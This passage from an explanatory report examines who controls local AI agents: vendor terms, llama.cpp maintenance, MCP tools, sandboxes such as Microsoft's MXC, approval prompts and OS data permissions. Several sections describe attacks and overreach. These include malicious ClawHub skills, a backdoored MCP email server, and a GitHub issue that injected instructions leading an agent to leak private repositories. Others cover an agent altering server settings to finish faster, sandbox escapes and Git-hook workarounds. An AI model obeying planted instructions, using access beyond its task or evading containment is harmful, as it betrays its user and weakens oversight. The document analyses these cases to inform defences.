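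Apple requires app makers to follow its acceptable-use rules and maintain reasonable guardrails of their own. They may not train another AI model on the output of Apple's models. They may not access those models "programmatically", meaning from their own code, unless Apple expressly permits it.

One developer ran into this last condition with a command called fm serve, which lets other programs on a Mac send requests to Apple's models. In *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, the developer asked Apple whether a publicly distributed app was allowed to use the command. The app would run it on the user's own Mac, stay within the user's quota and use only official interfaces. This approach would work technically, but the developer couldn't tell whether Apple allowed it.

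A platform vendor's terms are likely to have more effect than the licences on open-weight models, because the vendor knows who submitted an app and can remove it or cut off its access to the model.

### What an administrator's allow-list covers

At work, an administrator can add an allow-list, which names the software that may run and blocks everything else. An entry may identify a program by its publisher's signature, its hash or where it came from. This works well for deciding whether staff may use LM Studio, but less well for deciding which models they may use in it.

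Approving a runtime doesn't control which model it loads, because the operating system checks the program when it starts, and the runtime opens the weights later, as data. Approving a word processor likewise doesn't approve every document opened in it. llama.cpp has the same signature and hash whether it loads a model the company has tested or a copy that a stranger has retrained to ignore safety rules, so an administrator who sees only the approved program would find nothing wrong.

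Administrators can restrict which Linux containers run on a Windows PC, but they may not be able to control which AI models run inside them. *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Microsoft's new way of running these containers, for which Microsoft suggests local AI as one use. Each container starts from an image, a package holding a program and the files it needs. Through Intune, Microsoft's device management product, an administrator can turn the feature off or allow images only from approved registries, the servers that store them. If an approved image includes software for running AI models, a worker could still use Microsoft's new file-copying command to put an unapproved model into the container.

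To control the model itself, an administrator has to add a rule about the file. The administrator can have the runtime load weights only from a folder that staff can't change, or have it check each file against a list of approved hashes and refuse the rest. Both rules depend on blocking other runtimes, because a worker who can install one can get around them. The list of hashes also needs upkeep, since every compressed version of a model has its own hash. Blocking downloads from model hubs makes unapproved files harder to get, but a worker could still bring one in on a memory stick.

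### Who maintains llama.cpp?

Users of an open runtime can run only the models it supports, on hardware it supports, even though they seem to have the most freedom. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) studied who adds this support to llama.cpp, the runtime that both Ollama and LM Studio rely on. Georgi Gerganov started the project in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA on ordinary processors.

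The study covers 7,681 merged pull requests (proposed changes that the project's maintainers accepted) from March 2023 to March 2026. Lee and colleagues sorted the pull requests by which files they changed and linked contributors to employers through project membership, email addresses and GitHub profiles. They also read company announcements, blogs and project discussions to work out why firms took part. Individuals made roughly 65% of the accepted changes in the earliest quarters and about 30% by 2026. Companies and the project's core team made up the difference.

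By March 2026, llama.cpp supported 17 hardware backends, the parts of the code written for particular kinds of chip. The backend for Nvidia's CUDA software had received about 800 accepted changes, nearly twice as many as Apple's. Nvidia's engineers wrote a minority of them. Nvidia was more active in the backend for Vulkan, a standard meant to work on any maker's graphics chips, and accounted for about half of all changes there by 2026. One of its contributions added a feature that works only on Nvidia hardware.

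The companies that make the models do much less. They can publish weights and leave others to make them run on a laptop. Lee and colleagues looked at 69 model families with at least five accepted changes each, and the typical owner had contributed none of the changes to its own family. Owners accounted for 6.7% of the work on models overall, compared with 34.4% for the core team and 30.2% for people whose employer the researchers could not identify.

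In February 2026 Gerganov and the core team became employees of Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already contributed a script that converts models from its site into the format llama.cpp reads, and a feature that loads models directly from the site. The company can remove models from its hub, and it now also employs the people who decide much of what the main open runtime supports. Lee and colleagues argue that Hugging Face can have power over how people run models locally without preventing anyone from doing so. It can influence which models people find first, which ones work soon after release and where the runtime looks for models by default.

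This is good evidence of dependence, because a small group now does much of the work of keeping 17 backends running and adding each new kind of model. The counts are weaker evidence of power. A corrected typo and a redesign of the runtime's memory use each count as one pull request. The counts also leave out rejected proposals and don't show who had the authority to reject them. The drop from 65% to 30% is a drop in share, so it could partly reflect companies doing more rather than individuals doing less. Lee and colleagues caution that merged changes do not directly measure adoption, revenue or strategic importance.

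The counts also don't measure users' ability to leave. llama.cpp kept its MIT licence after the move, so anyone may copy the code, change it and continue it under another name. If Hugging Face stopped supporting a model for commercial reasons, existing copies would keep working, and others could add the support to their own copy. Hugging Face therefore has no power comparable to Apple's power to revoke a certificate.

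Copying the code is free, but maintaining it takes skilled people and money. The project had early financial backing as an independent company but still became part of a larger one. Lee and colleagues propose public funding for maintenance and a rule requiring developers of models above a certain size to supply tested code for at least one backend other than CUDA. The funding would make a rival version more likely to survive. Until then, Hugging Face probably has considerable influence over which models are convenient to run, but little over whether a model can be run at all.

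### The case for and against platform gatekeeping

The best reason to let platform vendors choose models is that vendors can update them. If a built-in model has a flaw that lets attackers reliably take over an agent with a malicious invoice, the vendor can send a corrected model to every device that accepts updates, even if the device's owner never hears about the problem. Someone using a downloaded file has to notice the warning, find a fixed version and install it, which many people won't do.

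Screening is a weaker reason because signing and malware scans catch some harmful programs but reveal little about how a model will respond to an unusual prompt. Apple even tells developers not to rely on its notarization checks to detect malware. App reviewers can look at what an app does with a model, but a later download may replace that model.

Supporters can also point out that a platform vendor is a single, identifiable company. A regulator knows whom to ask about Gemini Nano but may have nobody to ask about a derivative model released anonymously. However, vendors use their terms to shift much of the responsibility to others. Google makes developers solely responsible for the safety of their apps, and Apple disclaims liability for changing or removing its AI features. Vendors may still refuse to answer for the result unless the law requires them to.

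The drawback is that a few companies gain control over legal uses, such as homework apps for teenagers and some clinical software. Google may have good reasons to keep a small, error-prone model out of both, but its rules apply equally to careful and careless developers. Restricting fm serve would be harder to justify on safety grounds, because the developer planned to stay within Apple's interfaces and limits. Vendors also have commercial motives, which are clearest in the ban on using Gemini Nano to develop competing models.

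A company's control over the built-in model matters more when people can't easily use a different one. On a Mac or a Windows PC, a developer who can't accept the built-in model's terms can ship another model or tell users to load a model file. On an iPhone, the alternative model has to come in an app that Apple approves, so Apple controls both the built-in model and the main way to avoid using it. The case against gatekeeping is therefore much stronger for locked-down phones than for PCs, and competition rules on app stores matter most for those phones.

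Vendors could also give up some control without losing the benefit of updates by letting an app stay on a tested version for a few months, except when that version has a serious security flaw. Google's phones already keep two versions of the model for up to three days. Keeping the older one longer would take several gigabytes of storage and require Google to support both, but it would give a company time to retest its invoice agent before the model changed.

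## Who decides which tools a local agent may use?

A model that has read a folder of invoices can't act on them until someone connects it to a tool. The agent's maker usually supplies the first tools, such as those for opening files and running commands, and the user can add others written by strangers. An administrator or the platform vendor may limit what those tools can reach. A company the agent contacts, such as a bank or an online shop, may also refuse to deal with it.

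### A tool call, step by step

When the office worker's agent emails the invoice summary, the call to the email tool can go through six steps.

1. *Description.* The agent adds a description of the email tool to the model's input. It gives the tool's name, its purpose in ordinary language, and its arguments, which are the details the tool needs: a recipient, a subject and a body.
2. *Proposal.* The model outputs a short piece of structured text that names the tool and fills in the arguments. Nothing has happened yet.
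3. *Check.* Software outside the model compares the proposal with a set of rules, or asks the worker.
4. *Credential.* The mail server accepts messages only from someone who can prove their identity, so the agent or the tool supplies a password or an access token, a string of characters that stands in for one.
5. *Action.* The tool sends the email and returns a result, which the agent adds to the model's input.
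6. *Record.* The agent, the operating system or the mail server may write down what happened.

An agent can work without the check or the record, so they exist only if somebody adds them. The tool's description deserves more attention than it usually gets, because most users never see it and the tool's author can slip instructions into it, which the model reads as text like the rest of its input.

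### MCP servers, skills and who vets them

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common format for connecting agents to tools. The maker of an accounting program can write one MCP server, a program that offers tools to any agent that follows the protocol, instead of a separate connection for every agent. When an agent connects, the server sends a list of its tools with their descriptions and arguments. The server may run on the same laptop or somewhere on the internet. MCP sets the format of the descriptions but doesn't ensure that they are true.

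People also extend agents with skills, which are folders of written instructions for particular tasks, sometimes with scripts for the agent to run. A skill can do harm without containing harmful code, because its instructions can lead the agent or the user to download the code from somewhere else.

Vetting falls mostly to whoever runs the directory where people find these add-ons, and it can fail badly. In *ClawHavoc* (2026), Koi Security, which sells protection against malicious software packages, examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, the public directory for the popular open-source agent OpenClaw. It judged 341 of them malicious, about 12%, and traced 335 of those to a single campaign. The skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers and YouTube utilities, and told users to install a "prerequisite" first. On a Mac, the prerequisite was Atomic Stealer, a program that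 collects passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill.

The 12% is a share of listings, not installations. An attacker can upload hundreds of nearly identical skills with little effort, so the figure doesn't measure how many people lost anything, though it does show that the directory had almost no barrier to entry. OpenClaw's maintainers responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check the skills. Scanning should catch known malware, but it is less suited to detecting plain English instructions that tell an agent to do something unwise.

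An update can also make an approved tool unsafe. In September 2025, Koi reported that the first 15 versions of postmark-mcp, an unofficial MCP server for sending email, worked as expected, but the next version secretly copied every outgoing message to an address belonging to the server's developer. An administrator who had reviewed the code of an early version and then accepted updates automatically would have exposed the company's mail.

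Platform vendors and sandbox makers can limit the choice of add-ons. Microsoft (2025) previewed an on-device Windows registry for what it calls agent connectors. Calls to these connectors pass through a built-in MCP proxy, a program between the agent and the tool, where Windows can prompt for consent, keep an audit record and enforce containment. Docker runs agents in sandboxes that users can extend with kits. Because a kit's install commands have full privileges inside the sandbox, Docker's software accepts kits only from an allow-list of sources. By default, the list contains only Docker's own hub. Someone still has to check the kits themselves, because the list restricts only where they come from.

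### Why the model's judgement is not a permission system

Even if no add-on is malicious, the model still reads documents that other people wrote, and prompt injection in those documents can make an agent with valid credentials act against its owner's interests.

The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). Its researchers connected Claude Desktop, an AI app that runs on the user's computer, to GitHub through an MCP server. The test user had one public code repository and several private ones, and the access token covered them all. The researchers then posted an issue, a kind of public comment, in the public repository, asking for information about the author's other projects. When the user told the agent to look through the open issues, it read the private repositories and published details from them in the public one, including the user's salary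 and plans to move abroad.

GitHub had no reason to refuse the requests, because each came with a genuine token and stayed within that token's permissions. The attacker never stole a password or broke into the computer. The agent already had access, and the attacker only had to get the agent to use it. Invariant proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule that would have blocked the leak without depending on the model.

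Developers train models to ignore instructions in documents. This helps, but it is much less reliable against an attacker who studies the defence and keeps trying. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). Most of the defences had originally reported near-zero attack success rates, but attacks tailored to each one got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Newer models may resist better than the ones in that study, but an attacker can send a thousand invoices and needs only one to work.

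An agent can also overstep without an attacker. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's October 2026 announcement, describes a coding agent that changes a server's settings because that looks like the quickest way to finish the job. The company concludes that an agent "cannot be its own security authority."

### What a mediator does

A mediator carries out the check in step 3 and often controls the credential in step 4. Since it is ordinary software, text in an invoice can't talk it into anything. For the invoice agent, a sensible set of rules might look like this:

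- The agent may call the tools for reading files and sending email, and no others.
- It may read only the invoice folder and send email only to the finance manager, without attachments.
- It may send one email per session.
- The mediator keeps the mail password and uses it only after a message has passed the other checks.

The limit on frequency is easy to overlook, but without it, an agent allowed to email the finance manager could get stuck in a loop and send the same summary thousands of times. The last rule matters because a model that never receives a password can't repeat it. Varlock, a tool for managing passwords and access keys, works on a similar principle. Its proxy sits between a sandboxed agent and the internet and can release secrets only to internet addresses the user has declared in advance.

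Rules like these are easy to write for an email tool, which does one thing and takes three arguments, but much harder to write for a coding agent, whose main tool runs commands. The argument to that tool is a program the model may have just written, and no list of acceptable arguments could cover every program a developer might need. It makes more sense to run each program somewhere it can't do much damage than to judge it in advance.

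### Microsoft's containers for agents

Several companies already restrict what their own agents can do. Origin, a security research group, notes that OpenAI's Codex uses restrictions built into macOS and Linux, while Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs its agent inside a full virtual machine (a simulated computer) with a list of permitted network addresses. Microsoft, the maker of Windows, offers Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which any agent maker can adopt. MXC became generally available on Windows 11 in October 2026, and its code is open source.

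Microsoft gives the example of an agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to read and change the files in the website's repository and run the tools that build and test the site. It may also need to read the production server's settings to see how the site is deployed, but it should not be able to change them.

The developer writes this as a policy, a short structured file that lists the repository as readable and writable and the configuration as read-only. MXC translates the policy into restrictions that Windows applies to the agent's process. The agent can then read the configuration, but Windows blocks any attempt to change it, regardless of why the model, a plug-in or generated code made the attempt. The policy is outside the container, so the agent can't edit it to give itself more access. According to *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026), agents will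 be able to explain that a task needs a permission they lack, look for a safe alternative, or ask the user or administrator to act.

The example also shows a limit of containers. Docker warns users of its sandbox about Git hooks, small scripts in a repository that start automatically when a developer performs a routine step such as saving a version of the code. These scripts don't appear in the usual list of changes, so a developer who reviews the agent's work may miss them. The same would apply to any container that lets an agent write to a repository. An agent that could not change the server configuration itself could leave a script that changes it later, when the developer runs the script with full privileges.

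A container also doesn't evaluate what a permitted action means. MXC limits which files and network destinations an agent can reach. If the policy allows the company's mail server, MXC doesn't control whether a message goes to the finance manager or to a stranger. The invoice agent would need both a container around its code and a mediator that reads its emails.

While MXC was in preview, Microsoft warned developers that the default policies its own software generated were "overly permissive" and that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently", according to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, an August 2026 note on a personal website. On Windows, the preview could not yet exclude a particular path, so if the server configuration had been in a subfolder of the repository, a developer might have been unable to protect it without moving it. According to Varlock's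 instructions, Windows also did not yet enforce lists of allowed and blocked hosts. InfoQ (2026) found early commentators reluctant to treat MXC as a finished security product.

These warnings all concern the preview, and Microsoft may have fixed the faults before October. They are still a reason to want outside tests of the released version before trusting it with a production server. In *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft acknowledges research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. For riskier work, it proposes a stronger option that uses very small virtual machines, which the processor's hardware helps to isolate.

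### Whose name is on the action?

Whether a company can tell an agent's file deletion from an employee's depends on which identity the agent was using. Windows offers two main arrangements for an agent's identity.

With process isolation, the agent runs inside the employee's own session, the environment Windows sets up when a person signs in. This is fast and suits coding agents, but by default the agent's actions are hard to tell from the employee's. Windows can tag the processes an agent starts so that an investigator can separate them later.

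Session isolation gives the agent its own session and user account, so it can't see the employee's desktop, read their clipboard or type on their behalf. Windows assigns the account either a local identity or one from Entra, Microsoft's identity service for organisations, and attributes everything the agent does in the container to that identity. The first release supported only sessions without a visible desktop, so it didn't work for agents that have to click through older programs, such as some accounting software.

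Besides helping establish who was responsible for an action, a separate identity lets an administrator give the agent fewer rights than the employee, or suspend it without locking the employee out. In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced controls meant to restrict a risky agent while the employee keeps working. Its October announcement had said Entra would "soon" help distinguish agent activity from user activity on Windows, so companies that bought MXC at launch could contain agents before they could reliably identify them.

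### What if the developer sets loose limits?

In Microsoft's design, developers declare what an agent needs and Windows enforces it. Developers therefore set the limits, and they have the strongest reason to make them generous. Customers get annoyed when an agent is repeatedly denied access, and a developer can avoid their complaints by requesting the whole user folder. Windows would enforce that loose policy just as it would a strict one. Docker's defaults show how limits can end up too loose without any bad intent. Its sandbox permits some very broad groups of web addresses, including one that covers many Google services unrelated to AI, and Docker advises users to review the list and delete what they don't need.

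Microsoft says an administrator can overrule the developer. A company can use Intune to require agents to run in MXC and to set its own limits on their access to files and networks. The approach is good in principle, but only part of it had shipped by late November 2026.

| Control | What an administrator can do with it | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and permissive mode | Watch what an agent does before enforcing any limits | Generally available |
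| Defender protection for local agents | Record or block threats to a list of common agents | Generally available on one Defender plan |
| Intune policies for MXC | Set limits on files and networks for supported agents | Preview, rolling out |
| Intune software compliance policy | Cut off devices that run forbidden agents from company resources | Public preview |

In *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, an administrator's reading of the announcements, Burgerhout (2026) thinks the first of these deserves more attention. A company that blocks before it monitors tends to find that some developer's tool depended on what it blocked. Microsoft (2026) says it is still expanding coverage and enforcement for the Intune policies.

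The policies also help only with agents that use MXC. By October these included Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenClaw and the runtime LM Studio, and Microsoft expected Claude Code to follow. An administrator has to find and forbid any other agent. The new compliance policy identifies forbidden programs by a product code that Windows installers carry. An agent that an employee copies onto the laptop as a script has no such code, so this check would probably miss it. Burgerhout points out that Microsoft's summary doesn't explain how its broader discovery feature works or what counts as an agent, and would test that first.

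An unmanaged PC has no administrator to overrule anyone. A technically confident owner can write an MXC policy, since the software is free, but everyone else gets the developer's limits. The objection therefore remains strong for home users, who are also the least likely to notice that a policy is too loose.

### Do people read approval prompts?

Many agents leave the difficult cases to the user. The agent pauses, shows the command it would run or the email it would send, and waits for the user to approve it with a click. In principle, this puts a human in charge of each sensitive action.

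Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, so even an attentive user would approve most prompts, and the high rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. But attention fades, because someone who has approved the last thirty requests has little reason to expect trouble from the next one.

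Older research on phones comes closer to measuring whether people read permission requests. Felt and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users and watched another 25 in a laboratory. At that time, Android listed an app's permissions before installation. In both groups, only 17% of people paid attention to the list, and only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Installing an app involves fewer interruptions than supervising an agent, and Android has since changed how it asks for permission, so the study suggests a risk for agents but doesn't estimate how many people would read an agent's requests.

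The design of a prompt affects how often users dismiss it. Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million browser security warnings in *Alice in Warningland*. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only about a third of Firefox's, which looked different and took more steps to dismiss. The two browsers also had different users, so design may not explain the whole gap. Still, a gap this large makes it hard to blame click-throughs entirely on lazy users.

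Attackers also exploit this weakness. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) describes web pages that use a fake CAPTCHA or a convincing error message to persuade people to run a command or approve a request. A malicious invoice could similarly cause an agent to ask the user for permission, in a plausible request that the attacker had in effect written.

One remedy is to ask users for approval less often. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%, because actions inside the sandbox no longer needed approval. Users could then focus on the few that reached outside it. Another remedy is to let a second model approve routine actions, as Anthropic's auto mode does. In the company's tests, auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it also let through 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than the user wanted. Anthropic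 presents it as an improvement on switching off prompts entirely, which many users had been doing, and it probably is. For an action that nobody can reverse, such as paying an invoice, a fixed rule and a single well-designed prompt look safer.

### The service at the other end

A website's operator may object to an agent even if the user has granted it every permission on the laptop. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, the maker of the AI browser Comet. Comet's assistant can find and buy products through a customer's Amazon account. The browser runs on the customer's own computer and uses their login, although the assistant relies on models in the cloud.

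Amazon alleges in its complaint that Perplexity disguised Comet as an ordinary Chrome browser. When Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, Perplexity allegedly bypassed it within a day by releasing an update. Amazon relied partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against breaking into computers. Perplexity answered that an assistant working for a customer should have the same rights as the customer, and accused Amazon of protecting its advertising business.

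In March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, and ordered Perplexity to stop. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month. A preliminary injunction reflects a judge's view of who is likely to win, so it doesn't settle the law. But if courts uphold her reasoning, a user's consent will not be enough to authorize a local agent to enter an account on someone else's server.

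A similar dispute in China unfolded within days and without a court. In December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao assistant on a phone made by ZTE. The assistant had a system-level permission that let it read the screen and simulate taps, so it could operate other companies' apps without their cooperation. Users soon reported that WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, was logging them out. WeChat's owner, Tencent, said that it had taken no special action and that the assistant may have triggered existing security measures. Users had similar trouble with Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay. ByteDance disabled the assistant's use of WeChat, then restricted it in banking and payment apps and some games.

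Both disputes involve both security and commercial rivalry. A payment company has good reason to worry about software that taps "confirm" for its customers. Amazon and Alibaba also sell or are building AI shopping assistants, and they earn money from what customers see before checkout. An outsider can't easily tell which motive is behind a particular block.

Both services also had an identifiable company behind them. Amazon could sue Perplexity, and ByteDance had its own reasons to stay on reasonable terms with China's largest apps. An open-source agent that uses an open-weight model to drive an ordinary browser on someone's PC has no comparable company to sue, and its activity may look like that of a fast, slightly unusual customer. For such agents, a shop or bank has to rely on controls over its own accounts that work whether or not it can detect an agent, such as spending limits or confirmation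 on a second device before money moves.

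## Who decides which data a local system may read and keep?

An invoice agent needs to read data before it can act, and in the simplest case someone gives it one folder. An assistant is more useful if it can also see the calendar, mailbox and old chats, so its maker has good reason to ask for access to them. The operating system controls whether the agent can open each of these, usually after asking the user, but it has much less control over what the agent does with the contents, including what it keeps.

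### How an operating system grants access

A phone keeps each app's files separate from those of other apps. To read shared data, such as the user's contacts, an app needs permission through the operating system, which prompts the user and saves the choice. Desktop computers originally let a program open almost anything its user could. Apple has since moved the Mac closer to the phone's approach. According to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*, the system itself has enforced user consent for file access since macOS 10.15, released in 2019.

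macOS checks whether an app has permission to read protected files, so the protection doesn't depend on the app's good behaviour. In September 2026 the columnist Jason Aten wrote that Muse, Meta's AI agent, had read private messages without permission, which Meta denied. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) tried to find out whether this was possible by adding code to another Mac app. When the code tried to open the database where Apple's Messages app keeps its conversations, macOS refused because the app didn't have Full Disk Access, a permission that opens nearly every file on the computer. Reece then tried through Terminal, a program that can hold that permission, and macOS showed another prompt. Reece is fairly confident that Muse doesn't read the database without permission, but adds that it's very hard to work out afterwards what went wrong. Muse's own explanation didn't help,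 because the model had made it up.

Permissions like these each give one app access to one source of data, which works well when the app has one job. Users expect a calendar app to need the calendar, and most would notice a request for the microphone. An assistant can be given many kinds of tasks, so almost any request for access looks reasonable, and the user has to grant or refuse it before knowing what the tasks will be.

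A permission can also cover more than its name suggests. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026), an account of a Reuters investigation, describes a Meta employee who was surprised when Muse reminded her to reply to her sister on Signal, the encrypted messaging app. She hadn't given Muse access to Signal. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones, which often contain the message. Reuters repeated the result with help from Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, a research group. Muse read messages through notifications on Android, and through screenshots and Apple's accessibility tools for people with disabilities on a Mac. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

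Meta answered that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) points out that the tests don't show that Signal's encryption was broken, because the text was already readable on the recipient's device. Any agent with the same permission could read the same text, wherever its model runs. The sister, whose messages these were, never received a permission prompt that she could refuse.

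### What a permission to read leaves open

Suppose the office worker lets the agent read the calendar, the mailbox and the invoices. The calendar shows that a colleague is away every Thursday afternoon. Someone has emailed the team asking them to be understanding about it, and one invoice comes from a clinic. The agent could conclude that the colleague is ill. The worker agreed to let the agent read three sources of data, but the operating system never prompted the worker to decide whether the agent could combine them, draw a conclusion about someone else, save it, or mention it in an email next month.

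The saved conclusion is derived data, which also includes summaries, transcripts and search indexes. The controls on source data tend not to cover data derived from it. If the worker later withdraws the agent's access to the mailbox, the agent still has the index it built from the old mail. Deleting an email doesn't delete a summary of it. The index may also sit in an ordinary folder that other programs can open, which would undo the protection the operating system gave the original. An inference may also be wrong, and then there's no source document to correct.

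The agent's maker usually decides what to keep and for how long. An administrator can set a retention rule if the agent supports one, and data protection law may require an employer to have a reason for keeping such records, but the operating system enforces neither the rule nor the law.

Information-flow control is a stricter approach that attaches labels to data and carries them over to anything derived from it. An email that draws on anything from the personnel folder would then need approval, even if the agent had only read a summary. But a language model mixes everything in its input, and software outside the model can't reliably determine which sentence came from which file, so it has to give the output every label in the session. Once the agent has read from many sources, nearly everything it writes would need approval. Starting a new session for each task, with only the sources that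 task needs, reduces the problem, but the assistant then loses much of the convenience of having access to everything at once.

### Apple redraws the boundary on the Mac

On October 2, 2026, Apple told developers that it would add controls to Full Disk Access on Macs, so that users could grant it only through "very explicit user action". The notice did not itself give users any new way to refuse access. MacRumors' *Apple Announces 'Full Disk Access' Changes on macOS Due to AI Agents* (2026) connected the decision to always-on agents such as Muse and OpenAI's Dots.

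In its notice, Apple also explained that Full Disk Access bypasses the Mac's usual protections so that backup programs can work. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, called this "nonsense" after checking which apps on one MacBook had the permission. They included a launcher, a newsreader and an American football game from Apple's own subscription service. Voorhees still thought Apple was right to worry about agents. The list of apps suggests that people had been granting access to almost everything on their Macs for fairly small conveniences.

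A second permission, Device Control and Data Access, was just as broad. In macOS 27.2, a single switch let an app send email, edit photos, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any other app, according to Apple's description in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026). A user who wanted an agent to work in one app had to allow all of this or none of it.

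On November 16, in the second beta (test version) of macOS 27.3, Apple split the switch into Accessibility, now meant for assistive technology, and System & App Protection Override, for agents and other programs that automate work. With the second, users can choose which apps an agent may control, for example allowing Mail but not Messages. They can also have macOS ask every time. A menu bar indicator shows when one app is controlling another.

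The same beta changed the request for Full Disk Access. In *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS*, Heer (2026) describes the new default as picking specific folders. To grant access to the whole disk, a user must choose "Bypass System Protections" and then click three separate OK buttons in red text, one with a warning that the app could browse bank and medical sites as the user.

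By December 3, a third beta had added Private Folders, which lets an app ask for a particular protected folder instead of the whole disk. *Sabe quantos emails e mensagens expõe ao dar acesso a uma app* (Neto, 2026) reports that when an app asks for the Mail or Messages folder, macOS shows how many items the folder holds and the date of the oldest. macOS also warns that the app will be able to read messages that arrive later and could change, delete or export everything in the folder. Network drives and removable disks have separate prompts.

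| Date in 2026 | Change | What a user can newly refuse | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2 | Apple announces stricter controls on Full Disk Access | Nothing yet | Announcement |
| November 16 | Apple splits Device Control and Data Access, and offers a choice of folders | Control of particular apps; access to particular folders; permission that lasts beyond one use | Beta |
| By December 3 | Apple adds Private Folders | Mail, Messages, network drives and removable disks, each after a specific warning | Beta |

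The item count is probably the best idea here. "Access to Mail" is abstract, but a person who sees that it means 40,000 emails going back to 2009 can better judge whether to allow it. Apple may still change any of this before the final release.

### How much will the new Mac controls do?

Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* that permissions granted before the changes remain valid, so someone who had already given an agent access to the whole disk would have to withdraw it. Apple decides which apps may avoid the new warnings. Makers of backup and assistive apps can ask it for an entitlement, a special permission tied to the app, that keeps the old behaviour for new installations.

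The two permissions also overlap. In *System & App Protection Override*, an account of trying the beta, the Mac developer Tsai (2026) found that the override doesn't seem to include Full Disk Access, but that an app could still reach some of the same data by controlling other apps. A user who refuses an agent the Mail folder but lets it control the Mail app may still have given it access to most of their mail. Tsai found the settings confusing even with years of experience, partly because three panes describe what an app may "control". The Accessibility pane still describes apps controlling others as if they were the user.

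Alarming warnings about harmless programs may also end up getting as little attention as Android's permission lists did. Heer gives the example of Unclack, a tiny program that mutes the microphone while someone types on a loud keyboard. It has to monitor every key press, so macOS treats it much like a program that steals passwords. Tsai quotes a different complaint from Peter Steinberger, the creator of the agent OpenClaw, who couldn't leave an agent to build apps unattended on a Mac that held no personal data.

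Competitors have a better reason to object. Viticci (2026) says in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* that Apple's own assistant, Siri AI, has access comparable to Full Disk Access but doesn't go through the same prompts or appear in the same list. Heer expects most people to prefer the built-in assistant to a rival that comes with a page of red warnings. Viticci thinks the controls could help rivals, because someone who doesn't trust Meta or OpenAI with a whole Mac might trust them with one folder. That depends on whether those companies make their agents work with partial access, which Apple has told developers to prepare for.

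Users may already have to trust Apple because it wrote the operating system, but that only partly answers the objection to exempting Siri from a prompt. Siri can misread a document or follow an instruction hidden in one, and a user might reasonably want to keep ten years of messages away from any model. Offering the same choice of folders for Siri would remove most of the suspicion, and would be worthwhile for the protection alone.

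### Android's vault for personal data

Google wants to move the most sensitive data held by Android assistants out of the operating system's reach. In October 2026, *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) introduced Android on-device AI seal, or AISeal. Ang and Jiang expect assistants to rely on a knowledge graph, a database that links people, emails, messages and appointments across apps. The graph would hold a large amount of derived data, and a single theft could expose all of it.

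AISeal puts the database in a protected virtual machine. A hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath Android, divides the phone's memory and stops Android from reading the part assigned to the vault. The data is also encrypted in storage. Google designed the vault to stay secure even if an attacker takes over Android completely, which would ordinarily expose everything on the phone.

In the full design, a user asks the assistant to summarise the day's schedule. The assistant, running in the vault, queries the database, and a model in the vault writes the summary. Only the summary returns to Android, while the emails and calendar entries used to write it stay in the vault.

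So far, Google describes only the database as in use. AISeal currently uses AppSearch, an Android search library, as a reference implementation (a working example for others to follow), and phone makers may use their own databases instead. Running models in the vault depends on what Google calls "future integrations" with AICore, the service that manages Gemini Nano. Google also presents agents in the vault and strict limits on outgoing data as parts of the design. Until models can run in the vault, any model that needs the data must receive it outside the vault, where Android's ordinary protections apply.

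Google calls the vault "centrally managed". In practice, Google and the phone's maker would be in charge, since they supply the software inside it and decide which services may share it. The owner can probably choose only whether to use the features. Other apps can't look inside, and neither can malware that has taken over Android. But the same barrier would stop an owner with debugging tools, or a researcher who wants to know what the phone has inferred about its user. They would see only what the vault's software returns, so they would depend on Google or the phone's maker to build a screen that shows the stored data and lets the owner delete it.

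The limit on outgoing data also protects less than it seems to. The final answer "You have an oncology appointment at three" is short, but it's more sensitive than most of the emails behind it. Once it reaches Android, it's ordinary text. If the assistant showed it as a notification, an agent with access to notifications could read it, just as Muse read the messages on Signal. The vault would protect well against bulk theft of the database, but much less well against an answer appearing where another agent can read it.

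### Recall and the record of everything

Microsoft had already run into serious problems with derived data after announcing Recall in May 2024 for a new line of Windows computers called Copilot+ PCs. Recall would save a picture of the screen every few seconds, and models on the PC would extract the text so that the user could later search for something like a blue dress seen last week. Microsoft stressed that everything stayed on the device. It planned to turn the feature on by default.

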